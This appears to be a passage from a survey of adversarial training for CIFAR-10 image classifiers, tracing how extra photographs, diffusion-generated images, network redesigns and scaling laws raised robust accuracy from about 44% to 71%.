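These results suggest that the networks were short of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already trained a wide residual network that correctly labelled nearly all attacked training images and about 87% of clean test images, but only 47% of attacked test images. Because the network could withstand attacks on its training images, it was large enough and the training procedure was good enough to find suitable weights. Much of that robustness did not carry over to new images, and the natural remedy is to train on more images.

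A perfect fit to the training images is not necessarily harmful. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough, there are networks with almost no error on attacked training images that also do well on attacked new ones. They do not prove that training finds these networks, and in their analysis some gap between training and test robustness is unavoidable.

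### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues backed their argument with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each "image" is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, centred at θ and −θ. An image is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every number. The entries of θ are around 1 in size and σ grows with the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise on any single number is therefore much larger than the difference between the classes, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from all d numbers.

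The simplest learning method uses the numbers in one labelled image as weights, with the signs reversed if the image comes from the negative class. The classifier multiplies each number in a new image by the matching weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. If d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5, the total for a new image from the positive class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The total is therefore almost never negative, so one example is enough for ordinary classification.

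An attacker with budget ε can shift every number by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4.1, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker can lower the total by about 10,200, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages four labelled images instead, some of the noise cancels and the average absolute weight falls to about 2.2. The attacker can then lower the total by only about 5,400. This leaves 4,600, which is more than three standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is robust.

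The number of examples needed for robustness grows with ε²√d, so with 100 times as many numbers per image, the learner would need about ten times as many examples to be robust. One example would still be enough for ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging brings the robust error down to 1% once the number of examples exceeds a constant times ε²√d. They also prove that no learning method can do much better than guessing with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples.

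The proof of the second result uses a single change for each class. Anyone with the training examples can compute a best estimate of θ. When there are few examples, this estimate stays close to zero, and if all its entries are within the budget, the attacker can subtract it from every positive image and add it to every negative one. To someone who knows only the training data, the two classes then look identical. A robust classifier does exist, but the learner has too little data to find it. In the example above, a classifier that used θ itself as its weights would lose only 2,500 of its 10,000 to the attacker.

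The theorem doesn't determine how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, because photographs aren't Gaussian and the number depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues show this dependence with a second model, in which every number is 1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. A similar rounding layer helped on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Their most direct evidence from photographs comes from SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

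*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that extra data can make a robust model fall further behind an ordinary one.

### Half a million extra photographs

Labelling hundreds of thousands of new photographs by hand would be expensive, but most of the benefit doesn't require labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error much as the TRADES loss does, into an accuracy part that depends on labels and a stability part that doesn't. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a matching result for the Gaussian model: the few labels that suffice for ordinary learning also suffice for robust learning, given plenty of unlabelled examples.

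Carmon and colleagues then applied the idea to CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Most of that collection shows things outside the ten classes, so to find suitable images they trained a WRN-28-10 to recognise eleven classes, the usual ten plus "none of these". For each of the ten, they took the 50,000 highest-scoring images and left out any that closely resembled a test image.

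Next, an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave each of the 500,000 photographs a pseudo-label, meaning a label that no person has checked. Finally, Carmon and colleagues trained a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES on the original and extra images. They called the procedure robust self-training. Describing the extra photographs as "unlabelled" is slightly inaccurate, because the classifier that selected them had learned from CIFAR-10's labels.

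The new network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% and a clean accuracy of 89.69%, about six and five points higher, respectively, than the original TRADES network, which is somewhat deeper. Adjusting the weight β, by contrast, raises one figure but lowers the other. When Carmon and colleagues used the photographs for ordinary rather than adversarial training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero.

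Carmon and colleagues also tested the extra photographs with a certified defence, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. At a budget of 2/255, the photographs raised its provable accuracy, which holds against any attack within that budget, from 58.6% to 63.8%.

Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm. On SVHN at 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core training set alone, 86.0% with 531,000 pseudo-labelled images added, and 86.4% when those images had their true labels. Working independently on the same idea, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues found in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement from labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also kept only 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels in one test, and the network trained with the extra photographs was still more robust than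 one trained with all 50,000 labels and no extra photographs.

Each additional photograph helped less as the set grew, and the first 100,000 gave about half the gain of the full 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warn that this trend is hard to measure because the best training settings vary with the amount of data. The photographs have to be reasonably relevant, but robustness still improved noticeably when half were random images from the larger collection.

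### Adversarial weight perturbation

Another way to limit overfitting is to attack the network's weights as well as its images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) shift the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss during each training step, so the update has to reduce the loss for nearby weights too. This flattens the loss, so small changes to the weights have little effect on it. Flatter solutions tend to work better on new images.

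Without extra photographs, their WRN-34-10 has a clean accuracy of 85.36% and a robust accuracy of 56.17%, about three points above the TRADES network with the same architecture. With extra photographs, a WRN-28-10 reaches 88.25% and 60.04%, only half a point more robust than the network from Carmon and colleagues. The smaller gain with extra photographs is what one would expect if the method mainly makes up for a lack of data. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this reading, as it attributes most of the gain to less robust overfitting and finds that large changes to the weights reduce even the best robust accuracy reached during training.

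### The DeepMind sweep

By 2020 researchers had proposed many changes to adversarial training, but had usually tested them with different networks and settings. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 networks to measure the changes one at a time. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and early stopping, trained either on CIFAR-10 alone or on CIFAR-10 plus Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 photographs. The table gives the baseline's robust accuracy in percent and the gain in points from each change.

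| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| SiLU activation function | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Weight averaging (τ = 0.995) | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| Greater depth (WRN-46-10) | +1.22 | +0.99 |
| Greater width (WRN-28-20) | +0.98 | +1.49 |
| Greater depth and width (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| 3:7 ratio of original to extra images | n/a | +0.95 |

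Ten copies of the baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, so gains of a point or more are unlikely to be chance. A gain of a few tenths could easily be chance, especially because Gowal and colleagues trained two copies of each variant and kept the one that did better on separate validation images.

Larger networks did better, but their shape also mattered. A WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WRN-28-20, but it was 0.96 points more robust when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more robust when trained with the photographs as well. At a depth of 28, increasing the width from 15 to 20 added almost no robustness in either setting.

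The activation function is the operation that a network applies to the output of each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives its graph a sharp corner at zero. SiLU has no corner because it multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the number. Earlier work on ImageNet had credited smoothness itself with improving robustness. Gowal and colleagues found no such pattern on CIFAR-10, where the equally smooth softplus function did slightly worse than ReLU.

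Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network and updates it after each training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Here θ is the current weights and θ′ is their running average, which is used for the final network but not during training. At τ = 0.995, each step moves the average 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. The averaged network stayed near its peak robustness for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Averaging over too long a period can lower robust accuracy, as τ = 0.999 did by 1.25 points with the extra photographs. Gowal and colleagues suspected that averaging and adversarial weight perturbation have similar effects, so combining them may help less than their separate gains suggest.

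MART, an alternative to TRADES that treats misclassified images differently, gained 1.13 points on CIFAR-10 alone but lost 0.16 points with the photographs. In 2020, a WRN-70-16 trained with MART and the photographs scored 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

The last row of the table concerns the mix of original and extra photographs in each training batch. Carmon and colleagues had used half of each. Because there were ten times as many extra photographs, the network trained on each of them a tenth as often as on each original. Raising the share of extra photographs to 70% worked best. At 10%, robust accuracy was 51.79%, barely higher than without any extra photographs. The extra photographs didn't remove robust overfitting completely, since doubling the training time from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.43 points.

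Gowal and colleagues then combined the TRADES loss, SiLU, weight averaging, the 3:7 ratio and a new set of photographs selected with a different classifier. The new photographs had added 0.71 points to the baseline. If the five gains had simply added up, a WRN-28-10 would have reached about 63.0%. It reached 62.76%, so the gains overlapped very little.

### What the extra photographs were worth

The table lists the main networks of this period with their RobustBench figures. "Combined recipe" refers to the networks from the DeepMind sweep.

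| Method | Architecture | Extra photographs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | No | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Early stopping | WRN-34-20 | No | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Weight perturbation | WRN-34-10 | No | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Combined recipe | WRN-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
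| Weight perturbation | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| Combined recipe | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| Combined recipe | WRN-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |

The clearest comparison is between the two WRN-70-16 networks. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Gowal and colleagues also changed the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, but the schedule added only about 0.24 points. With Carmon and colleagues' original photographs instead of the new selection, the same network scored 65.06%, a gain of 7.9 points. The photographs raised the much smaller baseline network's score by 7.6 points.

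Improvements to the network and the training method raised robust accuracy less than extra photographs did. Without extra photographs, the better loss, the new activation function, weight averaging and a network with seven times as many weights together raised it by 6.3 points, from 50.80% to 57.14%. The WRN-28-10 from 2019, which was trained with the extra photographs, is more robust than the much larger WRN-70-16 trained without them.

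With original and extra images in equal shares, increasing the number of extra photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 raised the baseline score by 1.83 points, but increasing it to a million lowered the score by 0.23. Gowal and colleagues suggest that images further down the ranking were less likely to show one of the ten classes. The 3:7 ratio improved the million-image result by 1.32 points, so the larger set could still be useful. From 2021, researchers increasingly used generated images, which they could produce in far larger numbers.

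## Wide residual networks trained on generated images, 2021 to 2023

The best networks of 2020 were trained with extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators withdrew because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind replaced these photographs with images from generative models, which learn from a set of pictures to produce new ones like them. They trained the generative models on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the method needed no outside photographs. By 2023 networks trained this way had overtaken those trained with extra photographs and reached about 71% robust accuracy.

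### How generated images can help

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues followed the robust self-training procedure of Carmon and colleagues but replaced the photo collection with a generator. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images, generated a million images, and used the classifier to give each one a pseudo-label. Then they adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

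A denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) worked best as the generator. It is trained to remove noise that has been added to images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains.

The perturbation budget defines a small box around each training image, and adversarial training trains the network to classify every point in that box correctly. A new photograph normally lies outside all 50,000 boxes, and a large network can classify correctly inside all of them and still have a badly placed decision boundary between them. Generated images add boxes in the gaps, which leaves fewer places where the boundary can be wrong.

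This works only if the new images fall in the gaps. To check, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and found the nearest neighbour of every generated image, measuring distance with the features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. With an ideal generator, a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each set. For the DDPM, 29.3% were training images, 29.2% were test images and 41.5% were other generated images. Its images were thus no closer to the pictures it had trained on than to pictures it had never used, which suggests that it was not simply copying. Mixup's blended images did much worse, with about 90% having a training image as their nearest neighbour and only 4% a test image.

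Gowal and colleagues also prove that generated images can be as good as real ones for a network of unlimited size if three conditions hold. The pseudo-labels must be correct on all realistic images, the generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, and the generator must not produce images that fool the labelling classifier. A network of limited size wastes capacity on unrealistic images, so the proof for that case assumes that generated images follow the same distribution as real ones.

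No generator or classifier meets these conditions exactly, but moderate violations have a limited effect on robust accuracy. A WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy when the usual classifier, which had an accuracy of 95.68%, labelled the generated images. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, the same network still reached 58.15%, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

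### CutMix and the results of 2021

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues published the first results in March 2021, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They began with CutMix, which varies the training images by replacing part of one image with part of another. Earlier attempts to improve robustness with such methods had mostly failed, but they found that CutMix helped when combined with weight averaging.

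They attribute this to the quality of the weights being averaged. With ordinary cropping, robust overfitting adds worse and worse weights to the average, whereas with CutMix robust accuracy stays level and the average keeps improving. CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50% and that of a WRN-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later version of this half of the work, likewise concludes that methods that rearrange parts of images work best.

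A million DDPM images helped more than CutMix, raising the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy to 63.58%. Using both raised it to 64.20%. RobustBench also lists a WRN-106-16 from the same work at 64.58%, which is only 0.38 points higher with about 50% more layers.

Rebuffi and colleagues also combined CutMix with the 500,000 photographs used in the earlier work. This raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy from 65.88% to 66.56%, a record at the time, but lowered the WRN-28-10's from 63.05% to 62.06%. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to benefit from so much variety.

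Later in 2021, Gowal and colleagues generated 100 million DDPM images and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Their WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, half a point below the record set with photographs. Even their ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, more than the best WRN-70-16 of 2020 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The clean accuracy of their WRN-70-16 was 88.74%, compared with 92.23% for the one trained with photographs and CutMix.

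### The objection that no new information enters

A generator trained on 50,000 images derives its output only from those images and random numbers, so it can't add any fact about frogs or ships that the training set doesn't contain. This might seem to imply that a classifier can learn nothing from the generated images that it couldn't have learned from the originals.

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of examples applies to every learning method, including one that trains a generator first. But the results show that adversarial training had not already extracted everything useful from the 50,000 images. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on DDPM images, it scored 58.43% on the real test set, compared with 54.44% for the same network trained only on the original photographs.

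They also tried a very crude generator. For each class, they computed the average image and the main ways in which pixel values vary together, then drew random images with the same statistics. These images are extremely blurry, but replacing a fifth of each training batch with them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. This gain is weak evidence by itself, because repeated runs of the baseline had a spread of 0.39 points and 0.93 was the best result among several mixtures. But every mixture with 50% to 90% real images did better than real images alone. The generated images contain little information about what animals or vehicles look like, so they probably help by making overfitting harder.

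A good generator helps more because its design includes useful assumptions about how images vary, which let it fill the gaps between training images sensibly. A generator that fills these gaps badly is of little use. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, the network had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on real ones.

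Generated images help more when the generator has learned from additional real images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes taken from the much larger ImageNet. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The objection is therefore partly right that generated images can add only so much, although on CIFAR-10 they added a lot.

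### Wang and colleagues' method

Wang and colleagues kept most of the DeepMind training recipe but replaced the DDPM with a newer generator, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) of 2022. They compared generators by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones. On CIFAR-10, EDM had an FID of 1.82 and the DDPM had 3.28, though their images look equally good to the eye.

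Wang and colleagues first generated the images with a public copy of EDM trained only on CIFAR-10, using 20 denoising steps per image. Five million images took about 11 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, so 50 million would take four or five days.

Labelling is simpler than in the earlier work. This version of EDM takes the class as an input, so an image generated as a "cat" gets the label "cat". For experiments with a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth in each class. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

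The networks trained on a mix of original and generated images, with 50,000 images per epoch regardless of how many were available. With the larger generated sets, each epoch used 10,000 originals (20%) and 40,000 generated images (80%). Over 2,000 epochs, a network therefore trained on each original about 400 times, but on each of 50 million generated images once or twice.

Wang and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss (β = 5, with ten PGD steps of size 2), weight averaging and the SiLU activation function. Label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, added about half a point of robust accuracy.

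They trained the WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs, in batches of 2,048. It reached 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy, better than any earlier network of any size. They trained the WRN-70-16 on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, in batches of 1,024, and it reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. At the speeds they report, the smaller network took almost six days on four A100s and the larger one about two weeks on eight.

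### Which parts of the method mattered

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with different numbers of generated images, each time for 400 epochs in batches of 512. The table gives the network's AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch and at the best epoch, which they chose using separate validation images.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
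| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The network lost nine points between its best epoch and its last when trained without generated images, but robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 or more. A million EDM images also gave slightly more robustness than the 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues got from 500,000 photographs with the same architecture and twice as many epochs.

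The gains were small beyond a million images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the short training is at least part of the reason. These runs used 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 14 million over 400 epochs. A network trained this way can't use most of a 50-million-image set, so the last rows of the table are weak evidence of how much that many images can help.

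Longer training made a much larger difference. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.14% after 1,600. Extending training to 2,400 epochs added only 0.17 points. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. The extra images thus help largely because they let a network train longer without overfitting.

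To test the effect of image quality, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and trained on a million generated images each time. With five steps, the FID was 35.5 and robust accuracy was 57.78%, more than three points higher than without generated images. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.48 and robust accuracy of 62.81%, and 20 steps gave 1.82 and 63.35%. At 40 steps, both were slightly worse, at 1.88 and 63.03%.

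FID doesn't capture everything that makes an image useful for training. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, the StyleGAN2 generator had a lower FID than the DDPM, 2.57 compared with 3.15, but gave a robust accuracy of only 58.17% compared with 60.73%. Its images lay slightly closer to the training set, which suggests some memorisation. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of EDM that doesn't take the class as an input had an FID of 1.96 but gave 62.45%, less than the class-based version achieved with ten steps and a higher FID. The class-based version may have done better because its labels were more accurate, since the other version depends on a classifier to label its images.

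CutMix no longer helped when Wang and colleagues trained with a million EDM images. It gave a robust accuracy of 62.81%, half a percentage point less than ordinary cropping and flipping, and none of the other four augmentation methods they tried improved robust accuracy either. Perhaps the generated images already supplied the variety that CutMix had provided.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets and settings.

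### A redesigned network and a new loss

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, kept Wang and colleagues' training method and changed the network. They developed the design on ImageNet by making four successive changes to a ResNet-50. The table gives robust accuracy after each change, under ten-step PGD at 4/255. They trained these networks with a fast, one-step method and averaged each figure over three training runs.

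| Network | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.59% | n/a |
| + new depths and widths | 33.87% | +3.28 |
| + new first layers | 34.90% | +1.03 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 36.43% | +1.53 |
| + SiLU activation | 39.65% | +3.22 |

The first change makes the network deeper and narrower. Peng and colleagues divide the width of each stage by its number of blocks, then average these ratios over all stages except the last. Networks did best when the average was between 7.5 and 13.5. It is 32 for a ResNet-50 and about 35 for a WRN-70-16. The WRN-70-16 has 11 blocks in each stage, and its first two stages have widths of 256 and 512.

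The new first layers shrink the image less abruptly. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks rescale each channel of a layer's output by a factor that depends on all the channels. Earlier work had found that these blocks reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, but it had tested only sixteenfold compression of the channel information. Peng and colleagues found that less compression works better and chose fourfold compression.

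On CIFAR-10 they report only the combined effect. With 50 million generated images, the redesigned WRN-70-16 scored 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' original. SiLU can't account for any of this 0.38-point gain, because the original already used it. The gain was 1.39 points under 20 steps of PGD, so most of it disappeared under the stronger attack used for the scores above.

The gains were larger with a million images, at 3.45 points for a WRN-28-10 and 1.31 for a WRN-70-16. But Peng and colleagues' baselines were weak. Their ordinary WRN-28-10 scored 61.66%, while Wang and colleagues had reported 63.35% with the same architecture, batch size, and number of images and epochs. Against Wang and colleagues' figures, the gains shrink to 1.76 and 0.79 points. The redesign seems to help, but by less as the network and the training set grow.

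The other refinement, from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), modifies the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the TRADES loss. RobustBench lists the paper's WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million generated images, at 67.73% robust accuracy, 0.42 points above Wang and colleagues' network of the same size. Its clean accuracy is 0.28 points lower, at 92.16%, so part of the gain could come from the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In Wang and colleagues' tests, raising β from 4 to 5 similarly raised robust accuracy by 0.24 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.18 points.

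Neither lead is secure, because both are small enough to be sampling error unless the paired networks fail on nearly the same images. Results also vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 recipe five times and found a spread of 0.12 points, so two such runs would typically differ by about 0.17. That difference alone would not easily explain either lead, but combined with sampling error it could. Peng and colleagues' redesign has better support than the new loss, because it also did better in their comparisons with other training methods and network sizes.

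### Why 70 percent began to look like a limit

The table lists the main networks of this period with their RobustBench figures.

| Method | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM and CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| DDPM and CutMix | WRN-106-16 | 1 million generated | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| DDPM, longer training | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
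| CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| EDM | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| EDM | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| EDM, redesigned network | WRN-70-16 (modified) | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |

The best robust accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between October 2020 and the end of 2022. Training on images generated with EDM then added four points, but the next improvement was less than half a point. By then researchers had used most of the obvious methods, and several were producing smaller and smaller gains. Training the WRN-28-10 for 50% longer added 0.17 points. Replacing it with a WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many weights, added 3.4 points. Even after two weeks of training on eight processors, the best networks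 labelled 93% of clean images correctly but lost more than 22 points under attack. These results made it reasonable to suspect that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would not go much beyond 70%.

But these results don't establish a limit. The clearest plateau appeared when a single small network was trained for longer, and the larger network went well past it. As Wang and colleagues added generated images, accuracy on the training images fell while test accuracy rose. A network that no longer fits its training images may need more capacity instead of more data, and they tested nothing larger than a WRN-70-16. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a law relating robustness to FID, network size and the amount of training, and achieved the highest robustness reported until then with a larger network and more generated images.

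## The Livermore scaling study of 2024

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a network will perform from its size and the amount of training it gets. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then use it to plan large ones. Developers of language models already relied on such laws when Bartoldson and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fitted the first ones for adversarial training that also account for the quality of generated images. Their work led to the network that ranks first on RobustBench. The laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take far more computing than is feasible.

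### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million weights to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million. They used Wang and colleagues' training method but adjusted the batch size and learning rate to the number of images.

The images came from three generators. EDM, the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues had used, gave FIDs of 35.54, 14.26, 6.79, 2.48 and 1.82 with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 denoising steps. PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, gave 1.76. Discriminator Guidance, which uses a second network to steer a diffusion model towards realistic images, gave 1.65. For four of these seven quality levels, Bartoldson and colleagues generated 100 million images each and trained networks on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million of them. For the other three they stopped at 30 million. With eight networks, there were more than 230 combinations.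 The project took over 10²² arithmetic operations.

These runs trained each network only on generated images and used each image once, apart from rare repeats. Leaving out the original photographs, which Wang and colleagues had mixed in, lowers the scores, but the scaling law can then measure how much one more new image helps.

Running AutoAttack on every network would have taken too much computation, so Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss (PGD-40). The resulting accuracies tend to be about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack's. The scaling law predicts the TRADES loss on the test images, with β = 5.

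### The law

The main version of the law has three terms:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

L is the test loss, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training samples. A / N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B′ / D^β is the loss due to limited data. These terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively. E′ is the loss that remains when both N and D are unlimited. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

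B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images have a higher FID, which raises the floor E′ and lowers B′. A lower B′ shrinks the data term, the part of the loss that more images can remove. Adding more images therefore helps less when the images are poor. Once the dataset is large, the higher floor outweighs the smaller data term.

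For a WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the size term is 0.064, the data term is 0.109 and the floor is 0.561. The predicted loss is their sum, 0.733, and more than three quarters of it is the floor. To turn a loss into a robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This gives 70.8% under PGD-40. Doubling the network's size would add about 0.7 points, and doubling the number of images about 1.2.

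### The cost of training and how best to spend it

An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes (single runs of an image through the network). An adversarial training step takes about 27. The ten PGD steps use 20 of these, because each needs a forward pass and a backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the image. The attack uses one more to get the network's output on the clean image. Computing the TRADES loss on the clean and attacked images and updating the weights takes the remaining six.

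A forward pass through a wide residual network takes about 290 operations per weight, because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at many positions in the image. Multiplying by 27 gives the cost rule:

operations ≈ 7,822 × N × D

The rule was accurate to within 1% for every training run. By this rule, training a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, on 100 million samples takes 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. For language models, the usual multiplier is 6 instead of 7,822.

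If the budget is fixed, a larger network leaves less computation for training samples. Under the scaling law, loss is lowest when the network size N grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the number of samples D as the budget to the power 0.52, so both should roughly triple when the budget grows tenfold. The WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was far from this optimum. For the same 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, the optimum is a network with about 80 million weights trained on some 340 million samples. Their network was more than three times that size and was trained on less than a third as many samples.

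The loss changes slowly near the optimal network size, so a network half that size can be trained for longer to reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute. The smaller network then uses less compute each time someone runs it, which can easily offset the extra training.

### Three ways of fitting the law

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in three ways. Approach 1 finds the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of computation, then fits a power law to these points separately for each generator. The power law has no term for image quality and no lower limit on the loss.

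Approach 2 is the three-term law above. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated its main constants from the 40 runs on Discriminator Guidance images, then estimated the effect of image quality from three of the EDM datasets. The fitted law also predicted the losses on two datasets left out of the fit, EDM with six steps and PFGM++. It did poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

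Approach 3 fits all seven datasets by letting poor images limit the benefit of more data:

L = A / N^α + ( B / D + (Q × FID)^(κ/β) )^β + E′

As D grows, B / D approaches zero, but the part that depends on FID remains. A network trained on poor-quality images therefore stops improving sooner. Here, E′ rises only slightly with FID.

When fitting Approaches 2 and 3, Bartoldson and colleagues left out networks with fewer than 100 million weights that were trained on more than 10 million good images. These small networks could not make full use of that much data, and their losses were higher than the formulas predicted. Including them barely changed the constants of Approach 2.

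The table compares the approaches. The exponents a and b show how fast the best network size and number of samples grow with the budget.

| Approach | FID | a | b | Best loss at 10²⁵ operations | Floor (E′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.76 | varies | varies | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
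| 3 | 0 (hypothetical) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the three approaches give similar results, and the results do agree closely enough for planning a training run. All three imply that the network and the dataset should grow at roughly similar rates when the images are high-quality, and that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its compute budget.

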